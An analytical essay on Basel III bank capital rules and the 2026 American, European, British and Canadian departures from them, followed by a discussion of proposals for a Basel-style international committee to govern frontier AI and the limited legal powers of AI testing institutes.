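The Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, forecast that the reforms would leave world output 3.2% lower than it would otherwise be, according to GlobalCapital's *Financial Regulation*.

A higher common equity requirement makes a low estimate of risk more valuable to a bank, and does nothing to correct a bad one. A bank that reduces its risk-weighted assets by 100 needs 2 less common equity under a 2% requirement, but 7 less under a 7% requirement. Basel III therefore also needed limits on what a bank could gain by understating its risk.

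One is a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, measured with tier 1 capital. It applies even if every risk weight is wrong, whether the error came from a bank's model or from the Committee. Tarullo had recommended an international leverage ratio to the Senate in 2006, while warning that the American version ignored off-balance-sheet business and would need to change.

The output floor, which the Committee added in 2017, applies only to banks that use their own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. The next table compares three banks, each with total exposures of 1,000 and a tier 1 requirement of 8.5%, including the buffer. Each bank must meet the highest of the three requirements, shown in bold.

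| Bank | Standard risk-weighted assets | Model's figure | Capital under the model | Capital under the floor | Capital under the leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lender, cautious model | 700 | 600 | **51.0** | 43.1 | 30.0 |
| Company lender, optimistic model | 700 | 400 | 34.0 | **43.1** | 30.0 |
| Holder of bonds and mortgages | 300 | 200 | 17.0 | 18.5 | **30.0** |

If the first two banks have the same loans, the floor recovers only about half of the capital that the optimistic model removed. The cautious bank could also lower its own figure from 600 to about 508 before the floor had any effect. The floor stops extreme shading, but the German results suggest that a bank can still shade its estimates moderately without reaching it. For loans still under the standard method, the average weight was 61.6%, and the Committee's formula would have given 59%. Shading that took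 off another 12.5 to 17.5% would bring the result to roughly 79 to 84% of the standard figure, comfortably above the floor.

Other repairs limit the banks' estimates. The Basel Committee no longer accepts an estimated probability of default below 0.05%, except for governments, and does not allow the advanced method for some kinds of borrower. The Committee's *IRB approach*, the current version of the rule, also requires banks to multiply the correlation *R* by 1.25 for loans to financial institutions with assets of at least $100 billion, which raises the capital they need for lending to one another.

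The Committee had considered going further. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes proposals to end the use of models for loans to financial institutions and large companies. The final text still lets banks estimate how likely these borrowers are to default, but not how much the bank would lose if they did.

Lall wrote before the output floor existed, and he expected Basel III to fail as Basel II had, because the same banks had the same early access. The floor is some evidence against that prediction, since it reverses part of large banks' gains. But it came thirteen years after Basel II, and each country must still put it into law.

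### The case for simple rules

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England thought repairing the models was a mistake. In a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros, *The dog and the frisbee*, he compared regulators to a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing physics, by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. A simple rule can beat an elaborate one when the world is complicated and data are scarce, because the elaborate rule fits accidents of past data that will not be repeated. The accords had instead grown longer, from 30 pages for Basel I to more than 600 for Basel III.

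Haldane and Madouros tested the idea on about 100 large banks, using figures from the end of 2006. A bank's leverage ratio predicted whether it would fail in the crisis better than its risk-weighted capital ratio did.

Behn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Germany. A crude rule is easier to enforce than one that follows risk closely, so it may do more good if supervisors cannot tell whether a bank's risk estimates are honest, even though it is worse in theory. Supervisors have a great deal to check, since many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

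The German study helps to explain a weakness in Haldane's test. In 2006 most countries outside North America had no leverage requirement, so few of these banks had much reason to manage their leverage ratios. Once the ratio becomes the main rule, banks will look for ways around it, as they did with the American conduits, and the ratio may predict failure less well.

The usual objection to a leverage ratio on its own is that it encourages banks to take risks. For a loan of 100 to a company, with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, Basel's formula requires 2.4 of capital if the chance of default is 0.1%, and 11.2 if it is 4%. A leverage ratio of 3% requires 3 in both cases. A much higher leverage ratio would make the bank safer, but the bank would still have a reason to prefer the risky loans, and holding government bonds would become expensive.

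Tarullo accepted this and wanted each country's supervisors to deal with the risks that a leverage ratio could not measure. The Committee instead kept the models and added the leverage ratio. In his December 2025 speech, Esho said it would be naive to think that the Committee had perfectly balanced simplicity, sensitivity to risk and comparability between banks.

Using both ratios reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a bank makes only the safe loans in the example above and holds 3 of capital for every 100 lent. The leverage ratio requires all 3, but the formula requires only 2.4. If we ignore buffers and differences in what counts as capital, the bank could move about 7% of its lending to the risky companies before the formula required more than 3, whereas a leverage ratio alone would let it move all of its lending.

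## Whether the accord holds when the United States departs from it

The output floor and the other final parts of Basel III can limit the effect of an optimistic risk model only in countries that have adopted them. The Basel Committee first set a deadline of January 2022 for adopting them, then moved it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The United States, which had pushed hardest for the first accord, missed that deadline and was still working on its final rules at the start of December 2026. The version its regulators proposed in March 2026 would lower the capital its largest banks must hold. By then, regulators in London and Brussels had delayed parts of their own rules while they waited to see what the Americans would do.

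### From a 16% increase to a 4.8% cut

The Federal Reserve and the other two federal bank regulators made their first attempt in July 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), that proposal would have raised CET1 requirements by an estimated 16% at the bank holding companies it covered. Banks campaigned against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described a softer plan, which the agencies never formally issued. It included a 9% increase for the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the eight American groups that must meet a capital surcharge because their failure would threaten the whole financial system.

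Michelle Bowman later took over as vice chair for supervision, while Barr stayed on the Fed's board. On 19 March 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and published new plans, which would apply the 2017 Basel text to the largest banks, lower many of the standard risk weights for other banks, and recalculate the G-SIB surcharge. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the withdrawal. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records the staff's estimates of the new plans' effect.

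| Banks | Change in required capital, proposals alone | With proposed stress-test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| Other large banks | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Under $100 billion in assets | −7.8% | no separate figure |

These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a bank that must now have CET1 of 120 would need about 114 after a cut of 4.8%.

The second column matters because the Fed also sets part of a large bank's requirement through a stress test, which estimates each year how much the bank would lose in an imagined severe recession. The Fed was already planning to soften that test. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the board voted six to one on 30 September to approve the changes, which include a plan to average results over two years. The staff's 4.8% is based on the proposed version, so the final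 figure may differ somewhat.

On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The regulators had not issued the rules by 6 December. Gayed (2026) wrote in an investor newsletter that day, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, that the vote would be on 10 December. Even a vote in favour may not settle when the rules start to apply, because the March proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

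### Where the American version differs from the Basel text

Barr voted against all three proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that would lower required capital. Those he describes mostly concern trading and securitisation, two of the businesses that did the most damage in 2008.

The best-known departure is the treatment of market risk, the risk that the prices of a bank's traded assets will move against it. Under Basel III, a bank may calculate this risk with its own model, subject to the output floor. The American proposal has no output floor and uses the standard formula for market risk as a cap, so a bank whose model gives a higher figure than the formula may use the formula instead.

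Suppose the standard formula gives two banks market-risk assets of 200 each. One bank's model gives 120 and the other's gives 260.

| | Basel III, before the output floor | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with the low estimate | 120 | 120 |
| Bank with the high estimate | 260 | 200 |
| Average | 190 | 160 |

The cap lets a bank hold less capital when its model estimates low risk, but limits how much it must hold when the estimate is high. Because models err in both directions, this lowers required capital even if every bank estimates its risk honestly. Researchers have also found that large banks underreported trading risk when they were short of equity, which makes a one-sided rule harder to defend.

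The missing floor probably matters less inside the United States than the cap does. The American proposal would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, so models would still count mainly for market risk. If each bank in the example has another 800 of risk-weighted assets under the standard weights, its standard total is 1,000 and the Basel floor is 725. The bank with the low estimate has a total of 920. Even if its modelled market risk were zero, its total would be 800, which is still above the floor. With everything else on standard weights, the floor could affect only a bank whose market risk made up more than 27.5% of its standard total. Barr's other concern, that foreign regulators will copy the Americans and drop the floor, is more serious because their banks still model credit risk, so the floor restrains much more of their modelling.

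The American proposal would also reduce the extra capital that Basel III requires for assets that rarely trade, for which models have little price data. Basel III sets a lower requirement for securitisations that meet certain standards of structure and transparency, and the proposal would extend it to all securitisations.

But a count of downward departures doesn't show the net effect. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, calls the end of credit-risk models the most significant departure, and it makes the American rule stricter than Basel's. The German evidence that banks understate their default estimates suggests that this change matters a good deal. A Federal Reserve staff member told the board that, with all the adjustments taken together, the proposal was still calibrated higher than Basel.

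The agencies also weakened the leverage ratio before they turned to risk weights. The G-SIBs had faced a minimum of 5% since 2014, according to Stephen Cecchetti, Kermit Schoenholtz and Kress (2026) in *Courting Crisis*. From April 2026 each needs 3% plus half of its surcharge under the international method, which comes to 3.9% on average. The Basel Committee uses the same formula, so the United States dropped its own extra requirement without going below the international one. The agencies justified the cut by saying that risk-weighted requirements would remain the main constraint, and then proposed to lower those too. Barr calculates that the changes together would reduce the G-SIBs' tier 1 requirements by 6.0%, or $60 billion.

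### Bowman's case and the replies to it

Bowman calls the departures modest and says many of them have little effect on capital. Some exist because American law does not let regulators rely on credit agencies' ratings. Basel III lets countries with such a restriction give a lower risk weight to loans to sound companies, but only if the companies have publicly traded securities. The American proposal would extend the lower weight to sound private companies. Bowman thinks regulators should ask whether a rule matches the risk, and should not raise the cost of credit merely to conform to Basel. She says she would question whether the United States should take part in the Committee if it demanded "blind adherence".

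Her argument about double counting is stronger. Suppose a crash would cost a bank 10 on its trading. A market-risk rule might require capital of 10, and the stress test might add 8 for much the same crash, so the bank must hold 18 against a loss of 10. The proposals raise the Basel charges for market risk and operational risk, while the stress-test changes reduce the projected losses from both. The Fed's staff say the two sets of changes generally offset each other.

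Barr reaches a different result for trading. He says the market-risk and stress-test changes together would lower the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%. He and the staff could both be right if the new charge for operational risk offsets most of that reduction. Total requirements would then stay about the same while the part that protects against trading losses shrank, which is the opposite of what Basel III was meant to do after 2008.

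They also disagree about the G-SIB surcharge. The United States calculates it by the international method and by a broader American one, and the surcharge proposal would bring the American results closer to the international ones. Short-term wholesale funding, which is money that banks borrow from other financial firms and can lose quickly, makes up about 30% of a bank's score. The proposal would reduce that to the 20% the Fed originally intended. Barr objects that this funding grew from about 30% of the banks' risk-weighted assets in 2016 to 40% in 2024. The staff answered that it had stayed at around 20% of total assets.

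If both figures are correct, risk-weighted assets must have fallen from about two-thirds of total assets to about half. The banks may have bought safer assets, or assets whose risk weights were too low, as many did before 2008. By Barr's figures, the surcharge proposal would cut the largest banks' CET1 requirements by 3.8%, or $33 billion. He does support some of its technical changes, such as using yearly averages so that banks cannot lower their surcharge by shrinking for a day at the end of December.

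Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, supported asking for public comment and said that the Basel proposal would preserve the overall calibration of core requirements for the largest banks, so the board did not divide simply into supporters and opponents of strict rules. The staff expected requirements to remain at least as strict as before the pandemic. When a governor asked about bank failures, a staff economist replied that the changes could make failures and crises more likely, but only immaterially, and that capital would stay within the range that researchers consider best for society.

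That range is very wide. Kress and his two co-authors say that estimates go as high as 31% of risk-weighted assets, and that most credible recent work points well above the agencies' figure. They put the total cut for the largest institutions at nearly $88 billion, enough to lower the CET1 ratio from 13.4% to about 12.9%. A fall of half a point will not by itself make a sound bank fragile. Their stronger objection is that the agencies assumed banks would keep the same assets after the rules changed. Past experience suggests that banks will move towards assets whose risk weights are low for their actual risk, and will pay some of the freed capital to shareholders. The largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026, which Kress and his co-authors see as a response to the looser rules.

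### Whether strict rules push lending to non-banks

Bowman's other main argument is that high requirements push ordinary lending out of banks and into more lightly regulated firms. She mentions mortgage origination, mortgage servicing (collecting payments and dealing with borrowers) and business loans. Banks with large holdings of mortgage servicing rights currently have to subtract some of the rights' value from their capital. Under one of the proposals, the agencies would replace that deduction with a fixed risk weight.

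In theory she has a point. Kashyap and colleagues had the same worry, and the Basel Committee cannot resolve it because its members' agreement covers only banks.

Kress and his co-authors answer with American data showing that banks' share of credit to households and non-financial companies has been broadly stable since 2000, and that it rose between 2011 and 2016, as regulators phased in the first Basel III increases. This counts against a large general effect but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Non-bank lenders had lost much of their funding in the crisis, which could have helped banks win business regardless of changes in capital rules. A stable overall share can also hide a large shift in one activity, such as mortgage servicing, where the rule was unusually severe.

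They also ask whether such a shift would do any harm. If a loan moves from a G-SIB with little equity to a fund with a lot, the financial system may be safer. This reasoning fails if banks guarantee the non-bank lender, as they did with the conduits of the 2000s, so regulators would need to know who funds a non-bank lender and who has promised to support it. Where lending has moved to thinly capitalised non-banks, the three writers would extend regulation to those firms. That deals with the problem more directly than cutting bank capital does. However, bank supervisors usually need a legislature to give them new powers to do it, whereas they can lower a risk weight themselves.

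The evidence supports specific fixes, such as a better rule for mortgage servicing. It offers little support for lowering the surcharge on the eight largest banks or capping market-risk capital, neither of which has much to do with home loans.

### What other countries did

Switzerland applied the full 2017 text on 1 January 2025, without waiting for the United States or the United Kingdom. Credit Suisse had recently collapsed, and UBS, which took it over, was very large compared with the Swiss economy. In the terms of the earlier model, the Swiss valued safer banks at home enough to choose a strict rule even if others did not.

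The European Union applied most of the text on the same day, including an output floor that rises in steps from 50% to the full 72.5% in 2030. But the European Commission postponed the market-risk rules, which matter most to banks that compete with American banks in trading. It delayed them by a year in 2024 and by another year in 2025, until January 2027. EU law allowed it to delay them for up to two years if other countries' rules differed, so it has now used up that power.

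In June 2026 the Commission turned to a multiplier that offsets higher charges until the end of 2029. For example, if the new rules raise a bank's market-risk requirement from 100 to 140, a multiplier of about 0.71 brings it back to 100. The Commission justified this by citing the level playing field. Banks will still have to build the new systems and calculate the new figures, so the EU can later restore the full requirement by letting the multiplier lapse. Until then, the reform will add little or nothing to the capital these banks need for trading.

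Britain first planned to start applying the rules in January 2025 but has postponed them several times. In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority announced the latest general delay, pointing to uncertainty about American plans and to the competitiveness of British banks. Most of the British rules now start on 1 January 2027. The rules for market-risk models follow a year later, and the output floor reaches its full level in 2030.

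Canada had moved faster than any of these jurisdictions, but in February 2025 its supervisor froze the output floor at 67.5% until further notice because other countries were behind. The freeze is more worrying than the European delays because it affects banks' risk models of all kinds and because Canada had already adopted the rule.

These responses fit Simmons's account, in which a dominant financial centre changes its rules for domestic reasons and other countries adjust. In 1987 the United States used its dominance to raise standards abroad, and its delay is now helping to hold those standards down. The regulator's dilemma explains the other countries' behaviour better than it explains America's. Bowman mentions competitiveness, but her main arguments concern borrowers, non-banks and overlapping rules within the United States. Kress and his co-authors note that American banks have earned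 higher returns on equity than European ones throughout the period of stricter requirements, so foreign competition can't have put much pressure on them. An agreement that protects regulators from competition with one another does not stop a government from deciding that it wants its banks to hold less capital.

### What the Committee's reviews can force

The Committee's one formal response is its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. A team of experts from other member countries compares a member's final rules with the Basel text, estimates how much each difference affects that country's banks, and publishes a grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee also regularly publishes lists of which members have adopted which standards.

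The reviews have had some effect. Several members amended their rules during a review and received better grades as a result. A regulator that wants to correct a rule can also use a critical finding to argue for the change at home, much as Tamura thinks Japan's Ministry of Finance used the first accord.

But a determined member can ignore the result of a review. In December 2014 the reviewers graded the EU materially non-compliant and the United States largely compliant. One of their main objections was that European banks needed no capital against the risk that derivatives with many non-financial customers would lose value when the customer's credit weakened. The EU kept this exemption, and did so again when it adopted the final part of Basel III ten years later. No other member shut European banks out of its market.

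A review of the new American rules would have to wait until they were final. The reviewers could then say publicly that a cap on market-risk capital contradicts the Basel text, but they could not make the Fed remove it. Only national authorities could penalize the departure, for instance by requiring American banks' local subsidiaries to hold more capital. Barr seems to have such authorities in mind when he says that adopting Basel III would help foreign regulators regard American banks as subject to strong enough standards. Few governments are likely to impose such a penalty, because they want American banks in their markets. No group of other Committee members has the leverage over the United States that the Americans and British had over Japan in 1987.

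### Unravelling, or delay above a minimum

Barr and the three critics fear a race to the bottom. The American proposals would give other countries a reason to weaken their rules, and American banks could then cite those weaker rules when they ask for more relief. The European and Canadian decisions show that the first part has begun. The race could continue without anyone planning it, because in the game described earlier, a country that expects others to be lax does best by staying lax itself.

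A more reassuring reading is that countries are delaying further increases while keeping what they have already agreed. No large member has proposed a CET1 minimum below 4.5% or a leverage ratio below 3%. American requirements would return to roughly their pre-pandemic level, far above that of 2007, and the United States lowered its leverage rule only as far as the Basel formula. The EU's relief covers one type of risk and has an end date, and most of the rest of the 2017 text is in force there. The Committee also survived an earlier delay, when American regulators took more than three years to approve Basel II.

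Meeting the headline minimums is a lenient test of whether a country follows the accord, because the country can meet them while shrinking the risk-weighted assets they apply to. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 under the Basel text and must have capital of 10%, or 100. If national departures reduce its risk-weighted assets to 900, a requirement of 10.5% looks stricter but comes to only 94.5. Most of the disputed American changes work this way. Banks used the same method themselves under the first two accords, whereas here a regulator would reduce the figure for them.

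For credit risk and the minimum ratios, the evidence so far points more to delay than to unravelling. For market risk, the critics have the better case. The United States would put a cap where the accord has a floor, the EU has suspended the increase, and Britain has postponed its model rules, so the common standard has little force among the main trading centres. Several decisions over the next few years should make it clearer whether the accord is being delayed or is unravelling.

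| Decision | Would suggest unravelling | Would suggest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Final American rules | They keep the market-risk cap and set no date for compliance | They move back towards the Basel text and set a date |
| British rules due in January 2027 and January 2028 | Another postponement | Both start on time |
| Output floor outside the United States | More countries freeze, lower or drop it | It reaches 72.5% |
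| Committee's review of the American rules | The United States ignores a poor grade or leaves the Committee | It amends some of the rules |
| EU multiplier, due to end in 2029 | The EU extends it or makes it permanent | It lapses and requirements rise |
| National minimum ratios | A large member goes below 4.5% CET1 or 3% leverage | All stay at or above them |

The EU's decision on the multiplier may be the most informative of these. By 2029 its banks will have run the new calculations for three years, so the Commission will no longer be able to argue that they are unprepared. It will also know what the Americans did. If it lets requirements rise while American ones stay low, the accord will have held without its strongest member. If it extends the relief and again cites the level playing field, the capital that European banks must hold for trading risk will in effect depend on American decisions.

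## Proposals for a Basel-style committee of AI regulators, and who could enforce its rules

The Basel accords depend a good deal on US decisions, but they are still a rare case of rival countries keeping a common safety rule for a competitive industry over several decades. Some people want to do the same for frontier AI. They have said more about what a committee of AI regulators would do than about who would enforce its rules on companies and governments.

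### The case for copying Basel

In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chairman of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, suggested to a newspaper that governments could learn from bank regulators how to deal with AI. His reasons were that no country can solve the problem alone, and that bank regulators had gone on cooperating while governments in other fields had not (Prakash, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*, 2024). He did not describe a committee, its members or its rules. His speech that April, *Managing AI in banking* (2024), was about how banks themselves use AI. His experience is some evidence that technical officials can cooperate for a long time, but it does not show how they would start in a field with no equivalent of bank supervisors.

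The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner gives a fuller account in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), in which invited experts write about international bodies in fields from aviation to nuclear power. She identifies four purposes that the Basel Committee and similar financial bodies serve. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Purpose | For banks | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
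| Prevent regulatory arbitrage | Risky business does not simply move to the laxest country | A developer cannot avoid a safety test by releasing its model from somewhere else |
| Share information | Supervisors hear about risks they cannot see at home | An institute that finds a dangerous capability warns the others |
| Build working relationships | Officials know and trust one another before a crisis | Officials know whom to call when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system |
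| Apply peer pressure | Published reviews embarrass members who fall behind | Reviews show which countries really test models |

Skinner credits the financial bodies with coordinating ideas fairly well but objects that unelected officials write standards that often end up in national law. The stricter a standard is, the more likely legislators are to question it. The public also has trouble finding out who sits on the working groups, which makes them easier for an industry to capture. Lall made much the same complaint about Basel II.

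The chapter also compares the Basel Committee with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF has had more trouble getting countries to comply, partly because money laundering happens in many more countries than have large international banks. Frontier AI resembles both cases. Only a few countries have companies that can build the most capable models, so a rule on how companies develop and test them would need only a few countries to agree, as Basel did. But people can misuse a model almost anywhere, so a rule against misuse would need to cover many more countries, as the FATF's rules do.

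Microsoft concluded that governments should focus more on which functions of these bodies AI needs than on which body to copy. It wants international rules to build on industry standards and to be compatible across borders. Such rules would suit a company that sells AI in many countries, but they could also help regulators.

Leaders of several AI companies joined heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments not to splinter into separate regimes. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." These remarks come from *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published by Brookings, a Washington research institute that receives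 donations from Google and Meta.

The Brookings article recommends accepting the offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and companies should have to obey them. It also recommends that the standards cover how companies treat competitors and customers, for instance whether they give other firms access to computing power. This is a much wider remit than bank capital. The Basel members spent years arguing about a single ratio, and a committee that tried to regulate safety and competition together would probably take longer.

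The G10's central bank governors set up the Basel Committee in 1974. The article, which cites the Committee as a precedent, wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. That crisis led to Basel III and to the Financial Stability Board, a separate body that coordinates financial regulators. The mistake makes the precedent look quicker and easier than it was, because by 2008 the Committee had been meeting for more than thirty years and had already written two accords.

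Brookings is also too confident that Basel's standards were not voluntary in practice. A bank must obey its national regulator, but no one can make the regulator adopt the Basel text, as the American proposals of March 2026 and the European delays show. Unlike the Basel Committee, the FATF can put a country on a blacklist, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. Enforcement is central to the Brookings article, so the FATF would be a better main model for it.

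### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. The proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force and the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. A country would be certified if its own rules and enforcement met the common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

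The earlier two-regulator game shows why the scheme has two kinds of restriction. A country that stayed lax while the other was strict got a payoff of 4 if nobody punished it, and 3 if it became strict too. Exclusion therefore changes its choice only if it lowers the payoff from staying lax by more than 1. Suppose a country with a large home market would lose 0.6 from the import ban and 0.7 from the chip ban. It would stay lax under either ban alone, but together they would take away 1.3, so it does better by joining.

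Certification also addresses a problem that the Basel Committee has never solved. Each member would rather leave it to others to exclude firms from a country that falls short of the rules, and none acted when the EU received a poor grade for compliance in 2014. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate.

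But the restrictions would be much harder to apply than a refusal to let a foreign bank open a branch, because a customs officer cannot see whether the engineers who designed a car used an uncertified model. The United States has also limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 for military reasons, so Chinese officials might doubt that adopting a safety standard would end those limits. And if the organisation withdrew America's certificate, every other member would have to stop buying goods that American firms had made with AI. Few governments would do that, so the scheme, like Basel, would struggle to enforce its rules if its strongest member broke them.

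### Reasons to doubt that governments could repeat it

Time is one problem. The first accord took more than four years to get from Volcker's plans to a final text, and banks then had more than four years to comply. An AI standard proposed in December 2026 and moving at the same speed would have a final text in 2031 and take full effect in 2035. The Committee was slow because it worked by consensus and consulted widely, which is also much of the reason so many countries adopted the accord.

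The bank supervisors also had a clear problem to discuss. They had seen several banks fail, and all of them wanted fewer failures. Governments agree much less about which dangers from AI are serious. A capital rule is meant for bankers who take too much risk in pursuit of profit but mostly want their banks to survive. AI rules would also have to deal with people who set out to do harm and who won't follow a standard just because their government has signed it.

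This is a good argument against expecting a binding international standard within a few years, but a weaker one against starting a committee. The Basel supervisors had met for nine years before Volcker presented his plans, and the contacts they had built later helped spread the accord. Even if AI regulators could agree only on voluntary standards for now, they would get to know one another and have a text to revise when governments became more willing.

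Rivalry between states is a harder problem. Abiri (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025) describes a belief among politicians and companies in both the United States and China that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He argues that this belief limits regulation at home and reduces international agreements to declarations with no force. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, for example, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

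Bank regulators were rivals too, but they had a reason to agree because they were competing for business, and a common rule could stop each country from undercutting the others. A government that believes a lead in AI will bring military superiority may not want an equal rule, because it wants to stay ahead. In terms of the earlier game, it may prefer the outcome in which only the other side is strict, whatever the penalty.

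Abiri thinks this belief is mistaken. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules gains only a short lead. If governments accepted this, they would have less to lose from a common rule. But the same figures could persuade a government that a rival would overtake it as soon as it slowed down. The rapid spread of AI capabilities helps Abiri's case only if each side is confident that the other will slow down too, which requires some way of checking.

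### Whether AI regulators have legal powers

The twelve countries that agreed to the 1988 accord all had authorities that could inspect banks and make them comply. In the United States, regulators' power to set capital requirements had been secure only since a 1983 law. The nearest equivalents for AI are the government institutes that test advanced models, and most of them have no power to inspect developers or make them comply.

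The institutes' international network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government announced that members had dropped "safety" from the name and would concentrate on the science of measurement. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

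The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The document advises independent evaluators on matters such as how to choose a test, how to get a model to perform at its best, and what records to keep. It does not require any company to take a test or any government to act on the result. The guidance is useful, and it resembles the papers that Basel supervisors exchanged in the 1970s more than the 1988 accord.

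The British institute is probably the network's most experienced member. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it cannot force a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies." The institute regained access after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the reversal as a sign that the administration had become friendlier to international safety work, but the episode also showed that a phone call or letter from Washington could stop that work.

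American officials have few formal powers over the release of a frontier model. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing these models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model, but that the government gets no authority to approve or block the launch. The White House finished the details in August but did not publish them at the time, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without those details, foreign regulators can hardly copy or recognise the framework.

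The American government has shown that it can stop a release without such a framework. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal talks. The government acted case by case, with no published standard that a company could have met in advance.

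The table compares the main authorities at the end of 2026. The entries for the European Commission, the EU's executive, come from the EU's AI Act.

| Authority | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | No | No |
| American reviewers under the June 2026 order | No, companies take part voluntarily | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU |
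| International network of institutes | No | No |

Hassabis has proposed a US AI regulator resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes and enforces their rules under government supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, passing it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a similar plan. The administration drafted an executive order along these lines, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it did not go forward.

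Thomas thinks such a body would need an act of Congress to bind companies fully. He notes that an American president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and he would protect the new body with a private board whose members only the board could remove. This would make it an odd member of an international committee. Central bankers in Basel could bargain for their countries because they or their colleagues would write the national rules, whereas an American AI delegate would either answer directly to the White House or represent a private board. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be wary of a body that American industry funds, and they would reserve seats on it for allied governments.

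Other countries have moved slowly too. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, but Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, finds that the government has not decided how it will respond when it discovers a serious risk. The network's members also disagree about its purpose. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says its AI centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Bank supervisors also defended their national interests in Basel, but they had all accepted that the talks should end in a rule.

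### Whether a large market would shut others out

In 1987 the United States and Britain could threaten to keep foreign banks out of New York and London. The United States may be even more dominant in frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American. A binding American rule would cover those companies immediately, without any threat. The United States could then require foreign developers to comply as a condition of selling there. Thomas proposes forbidding cloud companies in the United States to offer a foreign model unless the new regulator has certified it.

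The current administration does not want to use its position in this way. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The September request to developers is also discouraging, because Washington used its influence over them to delay another country's safety tests, after using it in 1987 to make other countries' rules stricter.

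The EU is the most plausible substitute. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order their models off the European market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. This delay does not apply to the rules for general-purpose models. But the Commission has also postponed bank rules because American ones were late, and it could face the same pressure over AI.

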